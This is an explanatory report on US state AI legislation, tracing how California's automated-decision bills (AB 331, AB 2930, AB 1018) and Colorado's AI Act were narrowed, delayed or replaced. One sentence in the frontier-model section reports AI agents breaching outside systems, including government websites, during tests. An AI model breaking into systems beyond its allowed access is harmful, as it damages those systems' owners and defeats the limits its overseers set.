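# Reintroduced State AI Bills and the Negotiation of Regulatory Scope

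## How a state AI bill sets its reach and how bills return

State AI bills are proposals in US state legislatures to regulate how companies and public agencies build or use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, many have followed a similar course. A legislator introduces a broad bill, and the legislature lets it lapse, the governor vetoes it, or the state enacts it and later reconsiders. Within a year or two, legislators introduce another bill with the same aim, usually one that covers fewer companies or imposes lighter duties on those it still covers.

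Congress has left much of AI regulation to the states. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while states and private litigants acted on their own (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Two families of bills

One group of bills covers automated decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a mortgage, a flat or bail. Statutes usually call the software an automated decision system (ADS). California law already defines the term for an inventory of state agencies' systems, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) set out that definition in its analysis of AB 1018, a bill on such systems. Under the definition, an ADS is a computational process that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion and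 materially affects people. The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls and calculators.

Legislators worry about both bias and error. The main example of bias given by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014, which rated job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had found that the tool did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way, because it had been trained on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. As an example of error, the committee cites a sepsis prediction tool used by hundreds of hospitals, which a 2021 study found missed two thirds of cases.

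These bills share a few key terms. A developer builds an AI system and a deployer uses it on people, so a firm that sells tenant-screening software is a developer and the landlord who buys it is a deployer. One party can be both, and a deployer that substantially modifies a system may take on the developer's duties. A consequential decision materially affects a person's access to things like work, housing, credit, education or health care. An impact assessment is a written evaluation of a system's purpose, performance and risk of discrimination, which the developer or deployer normally carries out itself.

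The other family deals with catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The fear is that such a model will help someone build a weapon or attack infrastructure, or will do serious damage on its own. This risk is less remote than it was. Lau and colleagues note that in September 2026 AI companies disclosed new cases of AI agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during tests.

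A general-purpose model has no fixed use for a statute to name, so these bills define the models they cover by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Performing that many would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second. The laws also single out "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

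The families of bills therefore apply to very different parties. A bill on automated decisions can cover a simple statistical formula and the small landlord who uses it to help decide who gets a flat. A frontier bill covers neither and applies to a handful of companies, regardless of how their customers use the models.

### The four provisions

Four provisions largely settle how far a bill of either family goes. The sample clauses that follow are inventions.

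The scope trigger is the wording that determines which systems, models or decisions a bill covers. For example, a bill might say, "This act applies to any system whose output is a substantial factor in a hiring decision." If "a substantial factor in" were changed to "the sole basis for", the bill would no longer cover employers whose recruiters look at the score and then choose.

A size threshold exempts parties below some limit in revenue, headcount, people affected, training compute or training cost. If a bill says "Section 3 does not apply to a deployer with fewer than 50 employees", changing 50 to 500 extends the exemption to deployers with 50 to 499 employees. The choice of measure matters as much as the number. A headcount limit would exempt a ten-person firm that screens a million tenants, while a limit based on people affected would cover it.

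An auditor mandate requires a company to have an independent outside party check its system or its compliance. A bill might say, "A developer shall retain an independent auditor each year to review its impact assessment." If legislators change "shall" to "may," no developer has to hire an auditor. If they delete "independent," the company's own staff can do the review, and the mandate adds little to the impact assessment.

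Enforcement provisions set out who may sue or fine a company, for what, for how much, and after what chance to correct the violation. For example, a bill might say, "The attorney general may seek up to $10,000 for any violation that a company has not cured within 60 days of notice." Adding "or any person harmed" after "attorney general" would create a private right of action, making every rejected applicant a possible plaintiff. Without the cure period, a company could owe the penalty for a first offence.

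A change to one provision can make another ineffective. A bill may keep its full list of covered decisions and still lose most of its effect because only one small office can sue to enforce it. Similarly, a heavy penalty has no effect on companies that a size threshold exempts.

### The federal template

Much of the vocabulary of the automated-decision bills appeared before 2023 in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal proposal that has never become law. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker introduced it on 10 April 2019. The Congressional Record (2019) describes it as a bill to have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, require "automated decision system impact assessments" from entities that use, store or share personal information. IAPP's *A look at the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* names two privacy laws as influences, the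 European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act. Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Act again in 2025, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that has backed it from the start.

The latest Senate text, US Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), dated 25 June 2025, defines "automated decision system" very broadly, as in effect any computation whose result serves as a basis for a decision. It then narrows its scope with the term "critical decision", which means a decision that has a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a consumer in one of eight areas: education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing and legal services. The FTC could add comparable areas by rule. California's AB 1018 defines "consequential decision" in much the same words and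 lists nearly all of the same areas, plus sentencing, elections and government benefits, which are largely outside the FTC's reach. The overlap looks like borrowing, though drafters working from the same privacy statutes might have arrived at something similar.

The Act's size thresholds have two tiers. The upper tier takes in a company that deploys a system for critical decisions and meets any of these tests:

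- it has more than $50 million in average annual gross receipts, or more than $250 million in equity value, over three years;
- it handles identifying information on more than a million consumers, households or devices in order to develop or deploy such systems;
- a company that meets one of those tests substantially owns, operates or controls it.

The lower tier covers suppliers with more than $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value that provide a system they expect an upper-tier company to use for critical decisions. A vendor with $8 million in receipts is therefore covered if it sells résumé-screening software to a national retailer, but not if it sells only to small shops and holds data on fewer than a million people. The Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2025) presented the Act as a set of duties on "large companies", a description that fits the upper tier better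 than it fits such a vendor. A company that met the tests at any time in the previous three years stays covered, and the dollar thresholds rise with inflation.

The Act is milder on the other two provisions. It does not require companies to use an auditor. They must consult internal and outside stakeholders "to the extent possible", and independent auditing is one way to do so, along with participatory design and gathering feedback. The FTC would enforce the Act as it enforces its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. State attorneys general and other authorised state officers could sue on behalf of residents, but the Act creates no private right of action. It also does not preempt state law, so a state could go further.

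Neither chamber of the US Congress has advanced the bill. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists no Senate action after the referral to committee on the day of introduction, and LegiScan's entry for the House companion of September 2025, which has 31 Democratic sponsors, stops at the same stage. The companion's official title says "certain algorithms" where the Senate's says "automated decision systems", so the two bills do not yet share a term for what triggers coverage. The money thresholds have not changed since the 2023 version, which already had the $50 million and $250 million figures. A bill can evidently return without narrowing its thresholds, at least while nobody needs to bargain for its passage.

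### Where a text changes on its way

A state bill must clear several stages to pass, and its text can be reopened at each one. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* describes the sequence in California, the state with the most cases in this report. A bill goes first to a policy committee, which handles a subject such as privacy or the judiciary. A bill on a sensitive subject may go to two committees, and both must approve it. The bill's author can amend the text before a hearing, and other members can propose amendments that the author opposes. Before each hearing, committee staff write an analysis of what the bill would change, sometimes listing its main supporters and opponents. These analyses are often the best public evidence of why a clause changed.

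A bill that appropriates money or causes a state agency extra expense must also pass the appropriations committee in each house. An AI bill that gives a public agency new enforcement work usually qualifies, so its author has a budgetary reason, in addition to any political one, to reduce the agency's role. Bills above a certain cost can go onto the committee's suspense file by majority vote (Micheli, 2024, *CA Legislative Explainer*). A bill that does not get the votes to leave a committee is "held" there.

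The full house can amend the text again on the floor. When the second house has changed a bill, the first must concur in the changes or ask for a conference committee, usually three members from each house, to write a single version. An author who lacks the votes may prefer to leave the bill on the inactive file, which holds dormant bills that are ready for the floor, and take it off later. Legislative leaders sometimes put bills there in the last weeks of a session to prod authors into bringing them up.

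A California bill can wait for a second year because the state's legislative sessions last two years. Capitol Weekly's *Glossary of common California government terms, part I* defines a two-year bill as one that missed the first-year deadline for leaving its house of origin and carries over into the second year. It fails if it also misses the second-year deadline. A bill on the inactive file can also wait for the second year.

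The bill then goes to the governor. A veto sends it back to the house where it began, and two thirds of each house can override the veto, according to ACLU California Action's *Glossary of Terms*. The governor can strike single items only from appropriations, so a governor who dislikes one definition in an AI bill has to accept or veto the whole bill. The veto message gives the governor's reasons, which are the closest thing to a list of conditions for a legislator who plans to reintroduce the bill.

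New York has a way around that all-or-nothing choice, called a chapter amendment. The governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass a second bill to change it. The watchdog group Reinvent Albany describes a 2022 case in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"*. The legislature had passed a bill that let the state comptroller review certain contracts above $85,000 before they were signed, and the governor agreed to sign the bill if the threshold went up to $125,000. The governor, the leaders of both houses and the sponsors negotiate such changes in private. Most amending bills pass between January and March, and the original bill is the law until the governor signs the second one. The agreement is informal, but Reinvent Albany knows of no case in which anyone broke it.

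Governors do not always openly threaten a veto to get such changes, but legislators know one is possible. City & State (2021), a New York political magazine, quotes State Senator Diane Savino as saying "Sometimes you got to swallow it" about a 2015 deal to exempt New York City's public housing authority from a bill on mold.

Bargaining can continue after a bill becomes law. The legislature can postpone the law's effective date, which delays every duty without changing any of them. It can also repeal the law and replace it, as Colorado did with its AI Act in 2026.

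### Four kinds of return, and what counts as a concession

A bill can thus come back in four ways:

- **A new bill after a failure.** It has a new number and often no official account of what went wrong. AB 1018 was its author's "third attempt", in the words of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.
- **A new bill after a veto.** The author has the governor's reasons to work from, as with SB 53, which followed the veto of SB 1047 in 2024.
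- **A carried-over bill.** It keeps its number and changes by amendment between the two years of a session.
- **A rewrite of an enacted law.** New York's chapter amendments belong here, and so does Colorado's replacement.

Rewriting an enacted law changes who needs a deal. The author of a new bill has to win support because there is no law if the bill fails, but once a law is enacted, its opponents need a majority to change it. New York falls somewhere in between, because the governor secures a promise to change the bill while a veto is still possible.

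Bill numbers don't reliably show which earlier bill a bill came from. Chapter amendments always have their own numbers, and California legislators can replace a bill's entire contents with text on another subject, which the California State Senate's glossary calls a hijack. A bill lineage is therefore a series of bills or versions with the same aim, and usually the same author, regardless of their numbers.

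Identifying what a bill lineage has given up requires comparing its versions clause by clause. A change counts as a concession only if it reduces coverage, duties or enforcement. Renaming the same systems does not qualify, nor does clarifying a definition without changing which companies it covers. Some changes make a bill stricter, and City & State notes that a New York governor will occasionally hold out for a tighter provision. Bill authors may also include clauses they expect to trade away, and the comparison cannot distinguish the loss of such a clause from a real retreat.

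Some concessions barely narrow a bill. In April 2025, the Assembly committee described AB 1018 as requiring audits of deployers whose systems affected more than 5,999 people in three years. By July, the California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the figure as more than 6,000, which, read literally, raises the minimum by one person.

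## California's bills on automated decisions, 2023 to 2026

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assemblymember from San Ramon, has written three broad bills on automated decisions: AB 331 in 2023, AB 2930 in 2024 and AB 1018 in 2025. None became law. All three drew on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles the White House published in October 2022. As introduced, each would have required companies to examine their systems for bias and tell people when software helped decide something important about them.

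Each bill lost provisions as it moved through the legislature, but AB 1018 started out much broader than AB 2930 had ended up. It also added a requirement to hire outside auditors, which neither earlier bill contained.

### AB 331 and the right to sue

AB 331 covered "automated decision tools", which it defined as systems that used artificial intelligence and had been "specifically developed and marketed", or modified, to make consequential decisions or be "a controlling factor" in making them. An employer who asked a general-purpose chatbot to rank résumés would probably have fallen outside the bill, since nobody had built or sold the chatbot for that purpose. The bill did not define "controlling factor", so a vendor could also have argued that a score recruiters were free to ignore was not one.

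The list of consequential decisions had eleven headings: employment, education, housing, essential utilities, family planning, health care, financial services, criminal justice, legal services, voting, and a catch-all for benefits, services, and penalties. Employment included the automated allocation of tasks, and education included software that detects cheating.

Developers and deployers would each have had to write an impact assessment every year and send it to the state's Civil Rights Department within 60 days. The department could have fined them up to $10,000 for every day they used a tool without submitting one. The bill did not require an auditor. Deployers would also have had to notify the people concerned and, if the software alone made the decision, offer another process where technically feasible. A deployer with fewer than 25 employees could have skipped the assessment unless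 its tool affected more than 999 people a year, but it would still have had to give notice.

The largest change in 2023 was to enforcement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023), an analysis for a hearing on 11 April, describes a private right of action against developers and deployers for any violation, starting in 2026. Amendments eight days later narrowed that right. Under the new text, the California Legislature's *AB-331 Automated decision tools* (2023), only the attorney general and local prosecutors could sue over most violations. A private person could sue only a deployer, only for discrimination, and had to prove actual harm. A rejected tenant who never received the required notice could not sue over its absence, and without it might never learn that a tool had been used.

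The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) was leading nineteen trade associations against the bill at the time. Their letter of 4 April, CalChamber's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2023), said reducing bias was critical but argued that bias exists "whether the decision is human-made from start to finish" or involves new technology. Even with private suits limited, the bill stalled on the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file after winning two committee votes, according to Capitol Weekly's *AB 331 a lesson for future regulation of automated decision tools*. FastDemocracy's *AB 331* dates the stall to 18 May 2023 and the bill's formal death to 31 January 2024.

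### AB 2930 and the retreat to employment

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930 two weeks after AB 331 died. The private right of action had disappeared by the first committee hearing. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) lists only public enforcers, who had to give a company 45 days to cure a violation before suing. In AB 331, the cure period had applied only to suits for an injunction. Companies now had to hand over their impact assessments only when the Civil Rights Department asked. Enforcement became tougher in one respect, because prosecutors could seek $25,000 for each violation involving discrimination.

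Microsoft and Workday, which sells human-resources software, supported this version. A year earlier, the committee had named no companies among AB 331's supporters. The end of private lawsuits is the most obvious change that would appeal to such firms, though the committee does not give their reasons. CalChamber still opposed the bill. TechEquity, a group that campaigns on technology and economic fairness, and the state branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) would support it only if Bauer-Kahan amended it.

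By June 2024, Bauer-Kahan had widened the bill's scope. Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) describes a text under which an AI system had only to be a "substantial factor" in a decision to be covered, meaning an element "capable of altering the outcome". The vendor's marketing no longer mattered, so the bill would have covered an employer that used a chatbot not marketed for such decisions. People would also get an explanation after the decision and a chance to correct their data. If an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, the deployer could not use the tool until it had mitigated the risk. The committee listed TechEquity's political arm among the supporters and Google among the opponents.

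The same text contained concessions to deployers. The headcount exemption rose from fewer than 25 employees to fewer than 55, still with an exception for tools that affected more than 999 people a year. Before first using a tool, deployers could rely on the developer's assessment if they had not modified the tool and used it as the developer intended. The definition of algorithmic discrimination narrowed from "unjustified" differences in treatment to discrimination that other laws already forbid. State agencies got a compliance schedule that ran to 2031.

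That July, CPPA (2024), a staff memo to the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, recommended supporting the bill if it gave the agency enforcement authority and extended the opt-out beyond fully automated decisions to those in which a tool played a substantial role. Early drafts of the agency's own regulations covered technology that helped a human decide, but the rules it adopted in 2025 cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

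On 15 August 2024, the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 4 to 2 to pass AB 2930 with amendments that limited it to employment. The bill had previously covered ten areas, from education to voting, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Pared to Employment Acts* (2024) describes the cut as an attempt to reduce costs, which fits the committee's fiscal role. Public bodies are among the main users of automated decisions in areas such as benefits and criminal justice, so dropping those areas spared the state and its counties much of the compliance work.

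Employers would still have faced substantial duties. *Landmark AI discrimination bill stalls out in California legislature*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, lists advance notice to workers and applicants, an alternative process in some cases, and impact assessments by the developer and the employer before first use and every year after. A later text, in ETO AGORA's *California AB 2930 (Automated decision systems)*, adopted the term "automated decision system" and still required assessments to name each category of sensitive personal information the system used.

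The Senate amended the bill again on 28 August but never voted on it. Senator Thomas Umberg had it moved to the inactive file on 31 August, according to the action log of Plural Policy, a legislative tracking service. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reports that this happened about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned, and that Bauer-Kahan's efforts had helped inspire Colorado's AI Act.

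### AB 1018 returns wider

AB 1018, introduced on 20 February 2025, restored the areas that AB 2930 had lost and added others. It covered any ADS designed or used to "make or facilitate" a consequential decision. Software can facilitate a decision without being a substantial factor in it, so this test was the broadest of the three bills. Colorado's replacement law later used "materially influence". AB 1018's definition of ADS covered statistical modelling and data analytics as well as AI. By July the list of consequential decisions had sixteen headings, with insurance and places of public accommodation among the additions.

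The duties on developers centred on a performance evaluation, which they had to carry out before release and repeat at least once a year. For each use they approved, developers had to record:

- the system's expected accuracy and reliability;
- whether it would intentionally treat people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex;
- whether it was likely to affect such groups differently in practice;
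- whether any such difference was necessary, and what alternatives they had considered.

They then had to hire an independent auditor to check that the evaluation met the bill's requirements. A deployer whose system affected more than about 6,000 people in three years had to have an outside auditor assess how it had performed in use, before 2030 and every three years after that. A company that missed an audit deadline had to stop using or supplying the system. In April the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called independent evaluation "a substantial but controversial provision".

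AB 1018 would also give more rights to people subject to automated decisions. AB 2930 would have let them ask for an alternative only when software alone made the decision. AB 1018 would let them opt out of any covered automated decision system, with some exceptions. They would get one notice before the decision and another within five days after it, then have 30 days to correct their data or appeal. AB 1018 dropped the headcount exemption, so deployers of every size would have to provide these notices and appeals.

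Enforcement stayed with public bodies but became stricter. The attorney general, local prosecutors, the Civil Rights Department and, for employment, the Labor Commissioner could sue for a penalty of up to $25,000 for any violation, not just discrimination. The bill had no cure period. The Senate Judiciary Committee notes that these bodies could sue auditors as well as developers and deployers.

TechEquity and SEIU California now sponsored the bill. They and other supporters argued that protections had become more urgent because the federal government was retreating from AI regulation. CalChamber again led the opposition. In its April 2025 letter, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems*, it called the bill a "cost driver" and complained that it covered businesses of all sizes and even lower-risk uses. The Assembly passed the bill on 2 June by 50 votes to 16.

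### Concessions and delay in 2025

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 on 15 July, with amendments. CalMatters' *AB 1018*, a tracking page with the bill's successive texts, shows that the version printed two days later dropped the opt-out and the deployers' audits but kept the developers' audits. These were large concessions, because the bill no longer let people refuse an automated decision or required an outsider to check how a system worked once an employer or landlord had it.

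Cost was the next obstacle. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) collects estimates from public bodies. Local agencies and the courts might each spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million initially and about $24 million a year afterwards. Enforcement would cost much less, at around $2 million a year for the Civil Rights Department and no more than $2.5 million for the Department of Justice. Nearly all of the projected cost came from government bodies complying with the bill as deployers.

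Some of these figures rest on doubtful readings of the bill. The State Water Board feared that the definition of an ADS could include Excel workbooks, but the September text expressly excluded spreadsheets. The prison department said it used no systems it considered ADSs, but it listed several risk-assessment tools that might count. In May 2025 the California Department of Technology had concluded that no state agency used high-risk automated systems, which is hard to reconcile with large compliance costs across the government.

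The Senate amended the bill again on the floor on 5 September. The best-known change exempted generative AI, the kind of model that produces text or images, but only if nobody intended or advertised the system for consequential decisions. The exemption therefore applied to a general chatbot but not to a product built on the same model and sold for screening tenants. The amendments also limited the bill to systems that "profile" a person, meaning they take in personal information and produce a score or recommendation about that person.

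Other changes that day eased the remaining duties. Developers' audits would not begin until 2030, and developers could give deployers a summary of their assessments instead of the results. Companies would have to keep records for five years, instead of ten, after they stopped using or supplying a system. Courts would consider factors such as wilfulness and the defendant's net worth when setting penalties.

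A week later Bauer-Kahan made AB 1018 a two-year bill. CalMatters (2025) reported that the delay would allow more talks with Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents. On 13 September Senator Scott Wiener had the bill moved to the inactive file. Bauer-Kahan said the pause was "not a retreat from our responsibility to protect Californians".

LAist's fuller version of the same story, *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*, describes the opponents' reasons. Hospitals, the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente and the medical software company Epic Systems said the bill would harm patient care and raise costs, and objected to the audits due by 2030. TechNet, a lobby group whose members include Apple, Google and OpenAI, warned about jobs. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the costs would spread beyond California. The Judicial Council, which makes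 policy for the state courts, put the cost at up to $300 million a year and feared that judges would lose their pretrial risk-assessment tools. Many of those tools come from universities and non-profits with little financial reason to meet California's requirements.

Samantha Gordon of TechEquity gave a different account of the delay. She had seen more lobbyists working against AB 1018 that week than against any other AI bill. She thought it could still have passed, and that its backers had paused to work with the governor. If she was right, the bill had the votes but was unlikely to be signed, though there was no floor vote to confirm its support. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has audited algorithms for discrimination, doubted that state agencies had the resources to enforce the bill. She still valued its disclosures, because people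 cannot contest a decision by a system they don't know about.

### The rewrite of August 2026

AB 1018 stayed on the inactive file for eleven months. On 21 August 2026, near the end of the session, the Senate took it up again and replaced much of its content. The Senate amended the bill again a week later.

| Provision | September 2025 | 21 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings on the decision list | 16 | 7 | 7 |
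| Developer's impact assessment | Yearly | None | None |
| Outside audit of developers | From 2030 | None | None |
| Notice after a decision | Within 5 days, whatever the outcome | Within 30 days, adverse outcomes only | Same, with most details only on request |
| Correction and appeal | Whatever the outcome | Adverse outcomes only | Adverse outcomes, at deployers with more than 25 employees |
| Who can sue | Attorney general, some local prosecutors, two state labor and civil rights bodies | Same | Attorney general only |
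| Who can face a suit | Developers, deployers, auditors | Developers, deployers | Developers, deployers |
| Cure period | None | None | 60 days, until 2030 |

The new condition, an "adverse outcome", has two forms. The first is a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service. The second is a decision that gives someone materially worse terms than people in a similar situation, such as a higher price, where the difference is likely to limit or effectively deny access. A slightly more expensive insurance policy would not necessarily qualify.

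The condition's effect would depend on how often a deployer turns people down. A landlord whose software scores 100 applicants for one flat rejects 99 of them, so the condition would remove only one notice. An insurer that renews most policies on ordinary terms would avoid most notices and appeals. Employers were also exempt from giving notice after a decision when a system sorted résumés by genuine job requirements. Whatever the outcome, deployers still had to tell people beforehand that they were using a covered ADS, but a general notice on a website was enough.

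The rewrite deleted nine whole headings from the list of decisions, including utilities, family planning, criminal justice, legal services and elections. Removing criminal justice addressed the courts' complaint about pretrial tools. Employment, education, housing, health care, financial services, insurance and government benefits remained, but education no longer covered cheating detection, proctoring or student evaluation, and government benefits no longer covered penalties imposed by government. The Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026) mentions the narrowing of education and government benefits, but suggests a smaller cut overall.

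Without the assessments and audits, developers mainly had to keep records and give deployers instructions and technical information. They no longer had to investigate whether a system was likely to discriminate. In 2025, Gordon had described the dispute as one over "basic scrutiny of testing and informing the public", but the rewrite dropped the testing and reduced what the public would be told.

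The amendments of 28 August made the attorney general the only enforcer and required the office to offer 60 days to cure a violation if a cure seemed possible. Companies that broke the law knowingly, or that had already received a notice of violation, were not guaranteed this period. The maximum penalty stayed at $25,000. The amendments also exempted deployers with 25 or fewer employees from the requirements on corrections and appeals. This brought back AB 331's headcount measure, but without its exception for tools that affect many people.

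The same amendments added exemptions for medical laboratories, drug manufacturing, fraud prevention and checks against money laundering. The drafting shows signs of haste. An exemption for financial institutions still cited a paragraph of the decision list by its old number, which no longer existed after the renumbering.

AB 1018 died without a final vote, although some trackers still list it as in progress. Its last recorded action came on 30 August 2026, when the Senate ordered it to third reading, the stage at which the full house votes. It needed votes from 21 of the 40 senators and then the Assembly's concurrence, but FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* records no vote after that date. *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here's what they passed* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that lawmakers finished their work that week. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and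 Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) confirms that the session has adjourned and that this was its second year, so the bill cannot carry over.

### What the concessions bought

The clearest gain in support from a concession came early, when Microsoft and Workday backed AB 2930 after legislators removed its provision for private lawsuits. No later concession in this series of bills is recorded as winning over a comparable opponent or neutral party. Stricter amendments also won support. TechEquity moved from conditional to full backing in 2024 as amendments broadened the criteria for coverage and gave people new rights.

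There is little evidence that the later concessions won any votes. The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 to 16 while the bill still had the opt-out and both kinds of audit, and the much narrower text of August 2026 never got a vote. Narrowing may still have helped, because a bill usually passes more easily in its author's own house, and a concession may keep a bill moving without changing anyone's public position. In 2024, AB 2930 left the suspense file when it was narrowed to cover only employment, but it stopped on the Senate floor two weeks later.

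The business council's reaction to the rewrite suggests why the opposition held. The council called the changes "meaningful improvements" but stayed opposed because the bill would still create new compliance duties and legal risks specific to California, on top of existing privacy, employment and consumer law. A shorter list of decisions or a longer deadline does little to address that objection. The council made this statement on 24 August, before the attorney general became the sole enforcer, so it is not evidence of whether the final round of concessions would have changed the council's position.

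In the same session, Newsom signed SB 947, a separate bill limited to automated decisions at work. The Senate had narrowed AB 2930 to the same area two years earlier.

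## Colorado's AI Act and the law that replaced it

In a single session, Colorado enacted the kind of broad law that California's legislature has failed to pass three times. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, on 17 May 2024. After two years of delay and renegotiation, the state replaced it with SB 26-189 in May 2026. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a Democrat, sponsored both. The second law keeps the first law's notices and appeals but drops nearly all the requirements that would have made companies look for discrimination in their own systems.

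### The 2024 law

As enacted, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, a label that depended on how a system was used. Any AI system was high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision in education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. As in California's AB 2930, a substantial factor had to assist in the decision and be "capable of altering the outcome". This standard was easy to meet. A tenant score would qualify even if the landlord ended up ignoring it, as long as it had been part of the process and could have changed the outcome.

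Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on a protected characteristic such as race, age or disability. Because the definition included impact, the law also covered systems that nobody had designed to discriminate. A company that met the law's specific requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, but the attorney general could rebut that presumption.

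For deployers, those requirements included:

- a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology;
- an impact assessment of each system at least once a year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification;
- notice before a decision and, if it went against the person, the main reasons, a chance to correct data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible;
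- a report to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had discriminated.

Developers had to tell deployers how they had tested a system for bias and what they had done about it. They also had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems and warn the attorney general and known deployers when they learned of discrimination. Deployers could write the impact assessment in-house or hire a contractor to do it, and the law did not require an auditor.

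A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees was exempt from the risk programme, the impact assessments and a public statement about its systems, but only if it did not train the system on its own data, used it as the developer intended and passed on any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. A 40-person lender that trained a credit model on its own customers' records would not have been exempt. Exempt firms still owed people reasonable care, notices and appeals.

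Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A violation was a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Companies had a defence if they found and fixed the violation through their own testing, internal review or user feedback, and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework.

Forman, Glasser and Shah report in *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* that Polis signed the bill "with reservations" and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. In his letter, he also questioned regulating the results of AI use regardless of intent. More exemptions would not have resolved that objection, because it concerned the duty of care itself.

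### Two years of delay

The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Near the end of the 2025 session, Rodriguez introduced a package of amendments, SB 25-318, but abandoned it in committee about a week later. Legislators tried again in a special session that August but could not agree on a new text, so they changed only the effective date, to 30 June 2026. One House bill had proposed 1 October.

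Polis then turned to a working group. FPF, a privacy think tank, notes that SB 26-189 adopted several of the group's recommendations. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes a draft that already had the new law's vocabulary, record-keeping rule and special treatment of credit notices.

In April 2026 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued to block the 2024 law. The federal government, which had criticised the law in an executive order the previous December, intervened against the state. An order of 27 April halted enforcement. Rodriguez introduced the replacement bill on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The working group had already drafted much of the bill before the April order, so the order does not explain much of its content. The lawsuit and the June deadline may well explain why the bill passed in two weeks.

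Colorado's rewrite visibly increased support, unlike California's concessions. SB 24-205 lists nine legislators as sponsors, all Democrats. The signed text of its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), lists 45, nearly half the legislature, including several Republicans. Without a replacement, the stricter law would have remained in place, so even businesses that disliked regulation had a reason to back a milder version.

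### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

SB 26-189 covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. The law's duties apply when an ADMT "materially influences" a consequential decision. To meet that test, the output must be more than a trivial factor (a "non-de minimis factor") and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

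"Materially influence" is a higher bar than "substantial factor", mainly because of the second condition. Suppose a landlord runs a tenant score but rejects the applicant solely because of an eviction the applicant had disclosed. The score could have altered the outcome, which was enough under the 2024 law, but the 2026 law would not apply because the score did not affect the outcome.

A deployer's first duty is to give notice before a decision, but the deployer may not know until afterward whether the software's output affected the outcome. A cautious deployer will therefore notify everyone whose application the software scores.

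The list of covered areas is also shorter. It no longer includes legal services, and employment now means work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which leaves out many contractors. The law excludes advertising, fraud prevention and money-laundering controls. It also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way.

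### What people get, and who pays when things go wrong

The notice before a decision can now be a prominent public notice or a link near the point where a person applies. The 2024 law required deployers to notify the person directly where possible and to describe the system and its purpose.

An adverse outcome is a refusal, a cut or markedly worse terms, as in AB 1018's final text. After one, the deployer has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the ADMT's role in it. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The replacement law no longer requires the deployer to state the principal reasons for the decision, although a good description of the system's role might reveal some of them.

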